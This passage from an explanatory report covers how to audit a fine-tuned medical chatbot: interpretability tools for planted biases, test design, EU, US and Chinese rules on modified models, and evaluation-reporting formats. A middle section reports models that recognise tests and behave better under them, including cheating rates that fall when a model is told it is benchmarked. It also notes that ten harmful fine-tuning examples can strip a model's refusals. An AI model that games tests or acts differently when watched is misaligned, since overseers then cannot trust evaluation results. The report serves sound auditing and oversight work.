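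Wang, Bau and Wallace ran a similar comparison with medical biases, on models with 8 billion weights, like the hospital's. An agent investigated 163 models that had learned to diagnose rheumatoid arthritis in women, recommend aggressive treatment for young patients or choose low doses for Asian patients. The agent began with ten of each model's biased answers and had 15 turns to question the model. A judge then scored the agent's description of the bias from 1 to 5. All three white-box tools improved the scores for racial bias, but honesty steering lowered the score for age bias by 0.21.

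Success without white-box tools depended largely on whether the models mentioned the bias in their step-by-step reasoning (correlation 0.79). The hospital's auditor should therefore ask the chatbot to explain its reasoning on pairs of questions that differ only in the patient's age, sex or ethnicity. This takes a few minutes and needs no access to the weights.

Given these results, it makes sense for the auditor to search the outputs first and write down every suspicion before looking at the internal readings. The auditor can then see which suspicions the readings added, and a noisy tool cannot replace an output search that was already working.

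### How internal evidence can weaken a report

An accurate reading of a model's internals can still lead to a bad report if the writer cites it for a claim it does not support. *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (Yoo, 2026) tested this on audits of policy texts. Qwen 2.5, a model with 7 billion weights, wrote each report by identifying the duties in a passage from a law or policy and citing evidence for each finding. The internal evidence came from a second model, Gemma 2 with 2 billion weights, as it processed the same passage.

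A model wrote a report on each of 60 passages using each of ten sets of evidence, for 600 reports in total. One set contained only the passage and instructions. Others added notes on the text, readings from a single internal tool, readings from all the tools together, or both notes and readings. In the last set, which Yoo calls the shuffled control, the internal readings came from a different passage, and the model was not told.

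Human reviewers wrote their own account of each passage before seeing the reports, then scored the reports for four of the sets on a scale of 1 to 5. Grounding means that the main claims rest on specific words in the passage. Misuse means relying on irrelevant internal evidence or overinterpreting internal evidence, so a lower score is better.

| Evidence supplied | Correctness | Grounding | Usefulness | Misuse |
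|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes on the text | 4.68 | 4.52 | 4.68 | 1.00 |
| Internal readings | 4.60 | 3.25 | 4.00 | 2.50 |
| Both | 4.70 | 4.50 | 4.92 | 2.13 |
| Internal readings from the wrong passage | 3.63 | 2.67 | 2.63 | 5.00 |

Internal readings raised the average number of citations per report from 3.87 to 10.13, but grounding fell in 53 of the 60 cases. Readings from the wrong passage produced almost as many citations (9.65), so the number of citations does not measure whether the evidence is relevant.

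The reports with both kinds of evidence were the most useful, although misuse was higher in every case than with the notes alone. Yoo warns that the combined package's advantage over the notes may come from the quantity or variety of its evidence, since it had about 23 items and the notes had 3. Size is less likely to explain its advantage over the internal readings alone, which already had about 20 items. Adding three notes on the text to those readings brought grounding back up from 3.25 to 4.50.

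The most serious problem appeared in the shuffled control, where 39 of the 60 reports based on the wrong readings scored at least 4 for both correctness and misuse. The model could work out most of the answer from the passage and then cite irrelevant readings in support. Only three of the 39 included a warning that the evidence was weak. A reviewer who checked only the conclusions would have approved most of them.

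This was partly because some readings came with clear labels, such as "transparency". The model cited 93% of the available feature labels but only 3% of the steering results. When Yoo tested which parts of Gemma influenced its answers about duties, only two layers passed, and the result changed with the wording of the prompt. No layers passed a similar test on who held authority. The reports had treated readable labels as much stronger evidence than these results justify.

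These results do not show whether internal evidence helps in an audit of a model. Yoo's auditor had a text to interpret, and the internals of a second model were unlikely to add much to it. Both models were small, and no human auditor took part in the writing. The useful lesson is the shuffled control, a method that works for any kind of evidence.

At the hospital, the auditor could have an AI agent write the findings twice, once with the chatbot's internal readings and once with readings from a harmless fine-tune labelled as the chatbot's. Both sets should be the same size so that quantity does not affect the comparison. If both drafts reach the same conclusion with the same confidence, the chatbot's readings contributed nothing to it, and the final report should not cite them as support. For every internal finding, the report should also identify the answer or replacement test that links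 it to the chatbot's behaviour.

### Checking whether the model recognised the test

Auditors can also use internal readings to check whether a model's answers are trustworthy. A model that recognises a test may behave better during it than it does with real users. Anthropic examined this in the system card, or safety report, for Claude Mythos 5.2, a model it released in November 2026.

*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how an investigator with tools for reading a model's internals reviewed transcripts from an automated audit of its behaviour. A judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10, where 6 or more meant that the internal readings connected the model's awareness of being tested to a concrete choice it made. The share of transcripts scoring 6 or more was 43%, compared with 36%, 35% and 32% for three earlier models.

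That figure is a reason to be careful with the audit's other results, but it does not show how to correct them. cheema objects that the card gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of awareness's effect on the model's behaviour. The audit's results still hold if the model would have acted almost the same way with a real user, but they are too favourable if it suppressed serious misbehaviour.

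To find out, a developer can suppress the internal signs of awareness and run the test again. The blogger thezvi reports in *Claude Opus 4.6* that Anthropic did this with an earlier model and found modest increases in some kinds of misbehaviour. The internal reading leads to a measurement of outputs that an auditor can compare with a pass mark.

Auditors without access to the weights can change the prompt instead. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) told Claude Fable 5.2 that a task was part of a benchmark of its behaviour, and the share of runs in which it cheated fell from 34% to 7%. The same sentence had little effect on Claude Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. peralice describes the work, which took a couple of days, as very tentative.

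The hospital's auditor could ask the chatbot the questions about lethal doses twice, once as a patient would ask them and once with a sentence saying that this is a safety test. If the chatbot refuses much more often the second time, it behaves differently when told it is being tested, and the auditor should make the ordinary questions look as much like real patients' messages as possible. If the refusal rate stays the same, the chatbot may still have recognised the ordinary questions as a test.

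### When a second alarm adds evidence

The auditing agent described earlier, which reads the training data and questions the model, left a 36% chance that a flagged model was adversarial. That assumed that 1% of all the models were. Suppose an internal reading also raises an alarm. How much the chance rises depends on how often that reading raises an alarm among models that the agent has already flagged:

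L = share of flagged adversarial models with an internal alarm / share of flagged harmless models with an internal alarm

odds after both alarms = odds after the flag × L

The 56 correct flags and 99 false ones give odds of 56 to 99 after the flag, which is a chance of 36%. If L is 5, the odds rise to 280 to 99, a chance of about 74%, and if L is 1, they don't change.

For illustration, suppose the internal reading raises an alarm on 60% of adversarial models and 12% of harmless ones, which is five times as often. If its errors are independent of the agent's, these are the results for 10,000 models:

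| Agent | Internal reading | Adversarial | Harmless | Chance that the model is adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | Alarm | 34 | 12 | 74% |
| Flag | Clean | 22 | 87 | 20% |
| No flag | Alarm | 26 | 1,176 | 2.2% |
| No flag | Clean | 18 | 8,625 | 0.2% |

If an internal alarm is the only evidence, the chance that someone tampered with the model is just 2.2%, so the auditor should treat the alarm as a lead. If a flag is followed by a clean internal reading, the chance of tampering is still 20%, far above the original 1%. These percentages don't measure whether the chatbot is safe for patients.

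The 74% is wrong if the same innocent cause sets off both methods. For example, an internal method that lists medical words would probably raise an alarm on the harmless protein model that the agent wrongly flagged. If it raised an alarm on every model the agent flagged, harmless or not, L would be 1 and the second alarm would add no evidence, even though the method is five times as likely to raise an alarm on adversarial models as on harmless ones overall. If it raised an alarm on 72% of flagged adversarial models and 36% of flagged harmless ones, L would be 2 and the chance that the model is adversarial would be 53%.

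To estimate L, the auditor has to run both methods on models whose history is known. The copies with planted behaviours can supply the adversarial group. Harmless models that the agent flags are rare, so the auditor may have to make some by fine-tuning on text likely to confuse it, such as unusual but correct medical advice. Suppose the agent flags 11 planted copies and 12 harmless fine-tunes, and the internal reading raises an alarm on 7 and 5 of them:

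L = (7/11) / (5/12) = 1.5

The chance after both alarms is then about 46%, well below 74%. With so few models, the 95% interval for L runs from about 0.7 to 3.4, which puts the chance between 28% and 66%, and the report should give that range.

The way the auditor organises the work can also make the evidence redundant. If one agent sees the suspicious answers and then interprets the internal readings, it may find what it expects. A different person or agent should interpret the readings without knowing what the output tests found. Using a different judge model also helps. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* points out that evaluators from one model family may agree because they share assumptions. These precautions don't guarantee independence, because two separate teams can still mistake ordinary medical language for a planted behaviour. An auditor who has not measured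 L should therefore leave the chance at 36% and report the internal alarm separately, as a reason to investigate further.

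## What regulators ask for when a model has been modified

So far the audit has served only the hospital, but the supplier may also owe evidence to a public authority, depending on where it sells the chatbot and the criteria in the law there. Some laws consider how much computation was used to train the model, and others consider what the finished product is for. Few start from how far fine-tuning changed the model's behaviour, which is what an audit measures.

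### When a fine-tuned model counts as new in the EU

The EU's AI Act separates general-purpose AI models, such as the open model underneath the hospital's chatbot, from AI systems, the finished products that companies build on them. The provider of a general-purpose model is usually the company that developed it and put it on the market. It has to document how it trained and tested the model, inform the companies that build on it, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Under the Act, fine-tuning can produce a new model. *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a briefing by the law firm Orrick, points out that the Act leaves open which modifications produce a new model and who is then responsible for it.

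In July 2025 the European Commission tried to fill that gap with its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*. Under these guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the result only if the modification causes a "significant change in the model's generality, capabilities, or systemic risk". Systemic risk means the large-scale risk particular to the most advanced models. The Act presumes it for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations (single additions or multiplications).

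Since a significant change is hard to measure, the Commission added an indicative mark. The modifier normally becomes a provider if the modification used more than a third of the computation that went into training the original model. A modifier who cannot be expected to know the original figure, and cannot estimate it, uses a fallback:

| What the modifier knows | Mark for the modification |
|---|---|
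| The original training computation, C | C / 3 |
| Only that the original has systemic risk | 10²⁵ / 3, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations |
| Only that the original is another general-purpose model | 10²³ / 3, or about 3.3 × 10²² operations |

The Commission normally treats a model that generates language as general-purpose if its computation exceeds 10²³. Most models in each group used more computation than their threshold, so the fallback is usually stricter than a limit based on the model's actual computation would have been.

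The threshold applies only to outsiders. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) explains that if the original developer fine-tunes its own model, or pays someone to do it, the result is legally the same model. The developer then has to keep its existing documentation up to date. When a customer uses a hosted fine-tuning service, it is less clear who modified the model. The European Commission decides this case by case and suggests that control of the weights may be an important factor. A customer who never holds the weights could therefore argue that the vendor made the modification.

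A modifier whose changes exceed the threshold has to document only the modification. The technical file describes the changes and how the modifier tested them, while the copyright policy and public data summary cover only the new training data. The modifier sends the file to the EU's AI Office on request. If the original model had systemic risk, the Commission presumes the new one does too. The modifier then has to notify the Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model for systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft.

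These duties apply at once. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, but Mishcon de Reya's *GPAI model guidance and training data templates published by Commission* notes that a modifier above the threshold does not get that grace period. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, although they are not binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

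### The arithmetic for the hospital's model

For most large language models, the Commission accepts this approximation of the computation C:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens, counting repeats. Suppose the developer of the hospital's base model trained its 8 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens, and the supplier then fine-tuned the model on 50 million tokens, a high estimate for 6,000 short answers seen three times each.

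original training = 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³

one-third mark = 2.4 × 10²³

fine-tuning = 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (5 × 10⁷) = 2.4 × 10¹⁸

The threshold is 100,000 times the compute used for the fine-tuning. If the supplier did not know how the developer trained the base model and had to use the fallback threshold, that would still be about 14,000 times the compute used. The formula also overstates the compute needed to train a LoRA adapter, because that training skips part of the calculation for the frozen weights. The Commission allows a 30% error in these estimates, which is too small to change the result.

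Because the same model is on both sides of the comparison, the number of weights cancels out and the threshold in effect compares amounts of training text. To reach it, the supplier would have to train on 5 trillion tokens, a third of what the original developer used. The Commission chose a relative threshold because a fixed one would have applied to a modification of a large model but not to the same modification of a small one.

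The table applies the formula to four ways of modifying this model. The amounts of text are illustrative.

| Modification | Tokens | Operations | Share of the mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten harmful examples of 500 tokens, seen five times | 25,000 | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ | 1 / 200,000,000 |
| The supplier's patient answers | 50 million | 2.4 × 10¹⁸ | 1 / 100,000 |
| A large collection of medical text | 1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²² | 1 / 5 |
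| A second general training run | 6 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | 1.2 |

### Whether computation is the right trigger

The compute threshold spares small firms from the obligations of a provider. The European Commission says in its FAQ that most fine-tuning will not make anyone a provider, and that the vast majority of developers can build on existing models without excessive burden. Regulators also could not review documentation for every fine-tuned model. A company can calculate how much compute it will use before it starts training, but it could not predict the result of a safety test.

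But the amount of computation used to modify a model does not show how much its safety has changed. Fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, which overcame most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals in Qi and colleagues' experiments, would belong in the first row of the table. A company could also train on 6 trillion tokens, preserve every refusal, and still have to produce the full file on its modification. The guidelines describe computation as an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities, and do not present it as a measure of safety.

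The Commission could in principle act below the one-third threshold, because the threshold is only an indicator of significant change, not its definition. A ten-example attack on one of the most advanced models might well change its systemic risk. But the Commission says in its answers that modifiers become providers "specifically when" they pass one-third, so a company below the threshold can be fairly confident that the Commission will not act.

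The original provider may be responsible for a small modification. The Commission justifies the threshold partly by arguing that this provider cannot reasonably foresee how a modification above it would change systemic risk. This implies that the provider can foresee the effects of smaller modifications and should allow for them in its own risk assessment. That reasoning applies only to models with systemic risk, because providers of other models have no duty to assess it. For an ordinary open model with 8 billion weights, the rules on general-purpose models make nobody responsible for checking what a small fine-tune did.

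The Commission concedes that few modifications meet the criterion today, but calls it forward-looking because companies are using more computation to modify models. It may also consider benchmarks in future when deciding whether a model is general-purpose. A benchmark test for modifications would be closer to the purpose of an audit, but every small firm would have to run it, and the regulator would have to specify the prompts and the judge.

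### High-risk systems and substantial modification

The AI Act's second set of duties depends on how a system is used, so even a tiny adapter can trigger them. A system can be high-risk if it serves one of the sensitive purposes listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring or sorting emergency patients by urgency. It can also be high-risk if it is, or is a safety component of, a product that needs an outside assessment under the EU product laws listed in Annex I, such as many medical devices.

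Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the Act's requirements. The provider prepares a technical file covering the system's design, training data, risk management, human oversight, accuracy and security. The provider assesses some systems itself, while for others an approved outside organisation, known as a notified body, examines the evidence. The provider keeps the file for ten years and shows it to the authorities on request. Small companies can use a simplified form, which notified bodies must accept.

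Under the EU AI Act, a company that fine-tunes someone else's system takes over the provider's duties if it substantially modifies a high-risk system, or if it changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan it in the original assessment and it either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or changes the intended purpose. A substantially modified system needs a new conformity assessment. For systems that continue to learn after sale, changes that the provider planned and documented in the first assessment do not count as substantial.

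The auditor's measurements matter much more under this test than under the one-third mark. If the fine-tuned system is less accurate than the assessed version, or easier to manipulate, the change may have affected compliance. A paired comparison of the two versions is direct evidence on that point. Even if the comparison finds neither problem, compliance may still be affected, because the new version might serve a different purpose or the training data might no longer meet the Act's requirements.

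These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which the Official Journal published nine days before that deadline, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The official text now sets two dates:

- 2 December 2027 for the purposes listed in Annex III;
- 2 August 2028 for products covered by Annex I. COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, another law firm's briefing, includes medical devices in this group.

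A system placed on the market before the duties start to apply to it is exempt unless its design later changes significantly. The regulation's explanatory text extends this exemption to further units of the same type and model "as long as the design of that high-risk AI system remains unchanged". It adds that any significant change requires full compliance, including a conformity assessment. Neither passage makes clear whether a new adapter counts as a design change. A supplier that retrains every month should therefore record, for each release, what changed and why it considers the change insignificant. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if they are never changed.

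The same regulation helps companies that take over someone else's system. When a modifier becomes the new provider, the first provider has to hand over technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failures, and give targeted access for testing and validation. The European Union also made breaches of these duties subject to fines. A first provider can avoid the duties by clearly specifying that its system may not be turned into a high-risk one, so a company should check the terms before it starts work.

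A separate provision requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with whoever supplies the model inside it, covering the information and technical access the provider needs. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, unless the tool is a general-purpose model. This is a problem for providers who have downloaded a model's weights, because their only agreement with the supplier is normally the licence.

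### Illinois, California and New York

Illinois became the third US state with a law on the most advanced models when its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies to frontier models, meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. That total includes the original training and any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier model. A developer therefore cannot stay under the threshold by splitting one training run into a base model and several rounds of fine-tuning.

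The definition is less clear when someone other than the original developer modifies the model. Suppose a small company downloads a model that took 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train and adds a LoRA adapter. The total is above the threshold, but someone else did almost all of the computation. The law defines a frontier developer as a person who trains a frontier model "using computing power" of the required amount, which suggests that the small company is not one. No court has yet tested that reading. Most of the law's duties would not apply to the company anyway, because they cover only large frontier developers, whose revenue, together with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

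Any frontier developer that releases a new model, or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one, must publish a transparency report no later than the release. The report must give the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses and the restrictions. A large developer must add summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part, all in a machine-readable format. Catastrophic risk covers single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion of damage, through weapons, crimes a model commits without human supervision, or loss of control.

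The law does not define "substantially modified". Each large developer explains in its own published safety framework how it decides when a modification is large enough to report. A developer could choose a test based on capabilities and so not report a fine-tune that weakened refusals without making the model more capable. An auditor can check whether the developer followed its own rule, but the law provides no better rule.

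From 1 January 2028, or 90 days after first qualifying if that is later, each large developer must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of published documents, although the developer can insist on confidentiality and on-site reading, or forbid note-taking. The signed report has to contain:

- whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's framework and reporting requirements;
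- any material departures, with the reasons for them and recommendations;
- a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls;
- the people who took part and any conflicts of interest;
- the methods and the kinds of information examined.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and its Attorney General. It must keep the full version for as long as it deploys the model and for five years afterward. Only the Attorney General can enforce the law. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

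This is an audit of the developer's conduct. An auditor could sign the report after reading risk assessments and interviewing staff, without prompting the model. A developer that releases six fine-tuned versions in a year would need one audit, and the law does not require the auditor to test all six. The report can still show whether the developer reran its risk assessments after each modification.

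The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, when large developers must file a disclosure statement with the state. The framework and audit duties start a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The text gives no separate date for transparency reports, so they appear to be due from 2027, although the risk summaries in them refer to a framework that large developers do not need until 2028.

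The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine calls the laws of California, New York and Illinois "substantially harmonized". It considers them a national standard in practice because developers release the same models everywhere. California's SB 53 uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations, also counts later fine-tuning toward it, and requires a report for a substantially modified model. It gives developers 15 days to report most serious safety incidents, while New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois law give them 72 hours. Only Illinois requires an annual independent audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

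### Medical devices and banks in the US

The FDA, the US medical-device regulator, reviews predetermined change control plans before the modifications are made. Each plan has three parts. The first describes each planned modification. The second is a protocol for making the modifications, covering the new data, retraining, performance tests and their acceptance criteria, and how the update will reach users. The third assesses the benefits and risks of each modification and of all of them together.

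If the hospital's supplier sold its chatbot as a medical device in the US, the plan might allow retraining every three months on new answers from nurses. The protocol could require the new adapter to pass the tests for lethal doses and invented doses before release. The supplier would submit the plan with its original application. It could then make the agreed changes without applying again, if each change met the criteria and the supplier kept the results. A change outside the plan, such as advising parents about children's doses, could need a new application.

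Of the approaches here, this one fits fine-tuning best because the regulator sees the pass marks before anyone sees the results. But the approach depends on the manufacturer anticipating what could go wrong. If the plan tested only medical accuracy, an adapter that had become broadly misaligned would pass under a protocol the FDA had approved.

In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency told banks to have people independent of a model's developers validate it, and to validate material changes too. New guidance on model risk, which the US bank regulators issued in April 2026, applies when a bank retrains a statistical model for predicting defaults, but it leaves out generative AI. A bank that fine-tunes a language model to answer customers still has to manage the risk, but it has no list of the evidence its supervisors expect. It could sensibly follow the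 2011 principle and have an independent team repeat the validation after each material change, but it would have to choose the tests and limits itself.

### China's numerical requirements

China's national standard for the security of generative AI services, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025. Unlike the rules above, it sets numbers for the tests themselves. Providers of public services that could influence opinion carry out a security assessment and submit the results when they register with the cyberspace authorities. The main requirements are:

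| What the provider checks | Minimum size | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, read by people | 4,000 random examples | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, screened by software | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable |
| Answers to test questions | 1,000 questions, from a bank of at least 2,000 | 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | Bank of at least 500 | At least 95% refused |
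| Questions the model should answer | Bank of at least 500 | At most 5% refused |

The questions cover 31 risks. Many concern political content that a European or American auditor would not test, but the list also includes discrimination, privacy breaches and unreliable answers in fields such as medicine. The provider has to repeat the assessment after an important update, but the standard lets the provider judge which updates are important, much as Illinois does.

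Fixed numbers make results easier to compare and stop a provider from choosing a convenient limit afterwards. The last two rows also catch a model that passes by refusing everything. But the limit on answers is quite loose and the standard sets no relative limit, so a model whose share of unacceptable answers rose from 0.3% to 9% after fine-tuning would still pass. With 1,000 questions, a measured 90% is also uncertain by about two points either way, so a model close to the limit could pass on one sample and fail on the next.

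The sample sizes suit large training sets better than small ones. For the hospital's 6,000 examples, people would have to read two-thirds of the data. That is feasible, and they would probably come across two or three of the four answers that have no known author.

### The hospital's place in each regime

The table assumes that the supplier fine-tunes the 8-billion-weight model as described above and sells the chatbot in each place.

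| Regime | What triggers a duty | Evidence due | To whom, and when | Hospital chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose models | Significant change, indicated by more than a third of the original computation | File on the modification; copyright policy and summary for the new data | AI Office on request; summary public; duties apply at once | 100,000 times below the mark |
| EU, high-risk systems | Sensitive use, or a substantial modification | Technical file and conformity assessment | Notified body where required, before sale; authorities on request; from December 2027 or August 2028 | Depends on its intended purpose |
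| Illinois | New or substantially modified model above 10²⁶ operations | Transparency report; annual audit for large developers | Public, by release; audit report within 30 days, also to the state, from 2028 | Not covered |
| California and New York | Same computation threshold | Similar reports, no compulsory independent audit | Public, by release | Not covered |
| US medical devices | Change to an authorised device | Results that meet an agreed plan, or a new application | FDA reviews the plan in advance; manufacturer keeps later results | Covered if sold as a device |
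| US banks | Material change to a model | Independent validation | Supervisors, during examinations | Not covered; guidance excludes generative AI |
| China | Public service that could influence opinion; important update | Security assessment with fixed sample sizes | Cyberspace authorities at registration; repeated after the update | Covered if it meets the first condition |

Training the chatbot and its base model took about 7.2 × 10²³ operations in total, roughly 1/140 of the American states' threshold. Even if the total had exceeded the threshold, a wrong dose that killed one patient would not meet Illinois's definition of catastrophic risk.

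In the EU, what regulators ask for depends on what the supplier tells hospitals the chatbot is for. If it only explains how to prepare for a scan, it is probably not high-risk, and the supplier's main duty under the AI Act is to make sure patients know they are talking to an AI. If it advises patients who have missed a blood thinner, it is probably a medical device. EU device law requires an outside assessment of most software that informs treatment, so the Act's high-risk duties would apply from 2 August 2028, on top of the device rules already in force. If the hospital also used it to decide which emergency patients to see first, the high-risk duties would apply earlier, from 2 December 2027.

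The base model's developer did not intend it for any of these uses, and the supplier's 6,000 examples include questions about missed tablets, so the supplier would find it hard to claim that the chatbot gives only general information. If the supplier plans to retrain regularly, it should describe the retraining in the first device assessment, including the sources of new data and the pass marks for each release. Otherwise, it may have to argue each time that a new adapter is not a substantial modification.

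## Standard formats for reporting the evidence

The supplier of the hospital's chatbot may have to show the same test results to the hospital, an EU assessor and the FDA, and each may want a different layout. Several groups have proposed common formats to avoid this. A format lists the facts that must accompany a result and gives each one a fixed name and unit, so a person or program can find it in the same place in every report.

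Without those facts, a reader can easily misinterpret a score. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Meta's LLaMA model with 65 billion weights, which scored 63.7 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, in one report and 48.8 in another because the testers used different software to run the test. The same word can also refer to different measures. One script gives the Llama-2 model with 7 billion weights a perplexity of 5.47, and another gives 8.79 for identical predictions, because one divides the total by the number of tokens and the other by the number of words. An auditor who used the lower figure for the base model and the higher one for its fine-tuned version would report a serious loss of fluency that had not happened.

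### What current reports leave out

In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025) examined 20 evaluation reports on leading models, published between 2023 and early 2025 by developers and outside evaluators. They scored each report on nine items, with 0 for no information, 1 for a minimal account and 2 for a full one, and the overall average was 0.86. Reports did best on limitations (1.30) and on what the evaluators had tested (1.25), and worst on the evaluators' access to the model (0.35) and on how the developer had chosen and paid them (0.15). Thirteen reports gave no information about access, so a reader could not tell whether a finding of no hidden behaviour came from a few hours of questioning the model or from a search of its weights. Seventeen gave no information about selection or payment.

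Scores varied widely even within one company, with four Google DeepMind documents averaging between 0.56 and 1.44. The scores measure how much a report discloses, not how good the testing was, and they don't cover reports published since.

Batzner and colleagues collected public results in a shared database. In May 2026 it held more than 200,000 results, covering 22,235 models and 2,273 tests. The results came in 31 different formats. The table shows how often some of the details were present, with each format given equal weight.

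| Detail | Share of results that include it |
|---|---|
| Name of the model | 100% |
| Source of the test | 96% |
| Name of the measure | 77% |
| Number of samples behind the uncertainty | 30% |
| Service that ran the model | 27% |
| Temperature | 23% |
| Maximum length of an answer | 23% |
| Number of weights in the model | 3% |

*Evaluation Cards* uses about 102,000 results for 5,816 models from the same project's records. It found that 96.5% lacked at least one of the few settings needed to repeat the test. For most tests it looked for only two settings, the temperature and the maximum answer length, so even the remaining 3.5% may be hard to reproduce. Where a developer and an outsider had both tested a model on the same benchmark, the developers' records contained none of the basic settings and the outsiders' contained 16.6% of them on average.

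Also, only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of the pairings of a model with a benchmark. In 94 of 181 groups of comparable results from more than one organisation, the scores differed by more than the project's 5% threshold.

About 71% of the results in the shared database came from alphaXiv, a website for discussing research papers. Some of the missing details may be in the original publications, in a form the software could not extract. The figures therefore measure what a program can find, which matters to a regulator with thousands of records to check, but a patient reader might learn more.

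Undocumented changes to a published benchmark are a particular problem in tests of dangerous abilities. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) describe in *STREAM (ChemBio)* how OpenAI turned ProtocolQA, a multiple-choice biology test, into open-ended questions for its report on the o3 model, to make it harder and more realistic. Such a change can improve a test, but outsiders can interpret the new scores only if the developer documents the change fully.

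### Six proposed formats

These studies counted gaps, and each accompanies a proposed format. Two more proposals come from legal compliance. *Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable* (Cilla Ugarte, Patricio Guisado and colleagues, 2026) extends an existing computer security format, and *Position* (Wasi, Islam and colleagues, 2026) proposes a "risk manifest" that travels with an AI product across borders.

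| Format | What it records | Intended readers | What exists so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit Cards | Who did the audit, how, and with what access | Anyone deciding whether to trust an audit | Template and checklist |
| STREAM | How a developer tested for chemical and biological dangers | Outside experts and governments | Version 1, with a three-page template |
| Every Eval Ever | Scores, settings and, optionally, every answer | Researchers and their software | Database of over 200,000 results |
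| *Evaluation Cards* | Missing details and conflicting scores | Researchers and policymakers | Public tool covering 5,816 models |
| OSCAL extension | Checks, limits, passes and failures | Auditors and compliance software | Open-source software, tried on two systems |
| Risk manifest | Bias, energy use and sources of data | Regulators and buyers in several countries | Proposal |

An Audit Card can be a section of an ordinary report. It has six headings, under which the auditor describes who did the work, what they tested, how they tested it, what access and resources they had, how they were chosen and paid, and who reviewed the result. The auditor must also justify the main choices and state the assumptions and limitations. In the hospital's case, a reader would learn on the first page who paid the auditor and whether the auditor had the weights.

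STREAM is more detailed but narrower. It has roughly 20 questions for each benchmark, including how many items the test had, who or what graded them, exactly which version of the model the developer tested, and which safeguards were switched on. The developer also has to state what result would have proved its conclusion wrong, and whether it registered that condition in advance. If publishing a detail could help someone build a weapon, the developer gives it to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and includes a statement from that body in the report. A hospital could use the same arrangement for test questions that contain patients' details.

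Every Eval Ever is designed mainly for software to read. Each record is a text file with named fields, and converters produce it automatically from the output of three widely used testing programs. An optional second file holds every prompt and answer. Batzner and colleagues used such files to compare published results with their own reruns, and found that some models in the Pythia family had scored zero on one reasoning test because the published answers were blank, which the average score alone could not have shown. Nobody can alter a record once the project accepts it. Corrections are added separately, and conflicting results are kept side by side.

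*Evaluation Cards* presents those records to people. A researcher sees a list of missing settings, while a policymaker sees a sentence such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." The tool also traces each headline score to its source. For example, it traces a claim that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on a mathematics test called MATH to the advanced questions in MATH-500, a smaller version of the test.

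The security format behind the fifth proposal is OSCAL, the Open Security Controls Assessment Language, which NIST developed. The US programme that approves cloud services for government use, FedRAMP, requires it. Cilla Ugarte and colleagues add 16 properties for AI. A compliance officer writes each check as a measure, a comparison and a limit, and links it to the risk it addresses. The software then works through these steps:

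1. It computes hashes of the training data and the finished weights.
2. It measures the data or the model and stores each measurement as an "observation".
3. It compares the measurement with the limit and stores the outcome as a "finding", either satisfied or not satisfied.
4. If a check fails, it creates a "risk" entry and a repair task. It can also stop the training, if the compliance officer has chosen that setting.

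Cilla Ugarte and colleagues tried the format on a simple credit-scoring model and a system for analysing medical images. The credit data covered 1,000 people. Four of the five checks passed, but the ratio between age groups was 0.286, below the minimum of 0.50, so the software opened a repair task. Two trials by the format's designers are weak evidence that it would work for a language model. Cilla Ugarte works for Venturalítica, whose toolkit implements the format, and so has an interest in its adoption.

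Wasi and colleagues compare their manifest to the nutrition label on food. It requires the developer to report at least one overall measure of fairness and one for subgroups, the energy used to produce answers, and a summary of where the training data came from. Wasi and colleagues hope that buyers will make the manifest compulsory in practice, as US government purchasing did for lists of software components.

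### Official forms and standards

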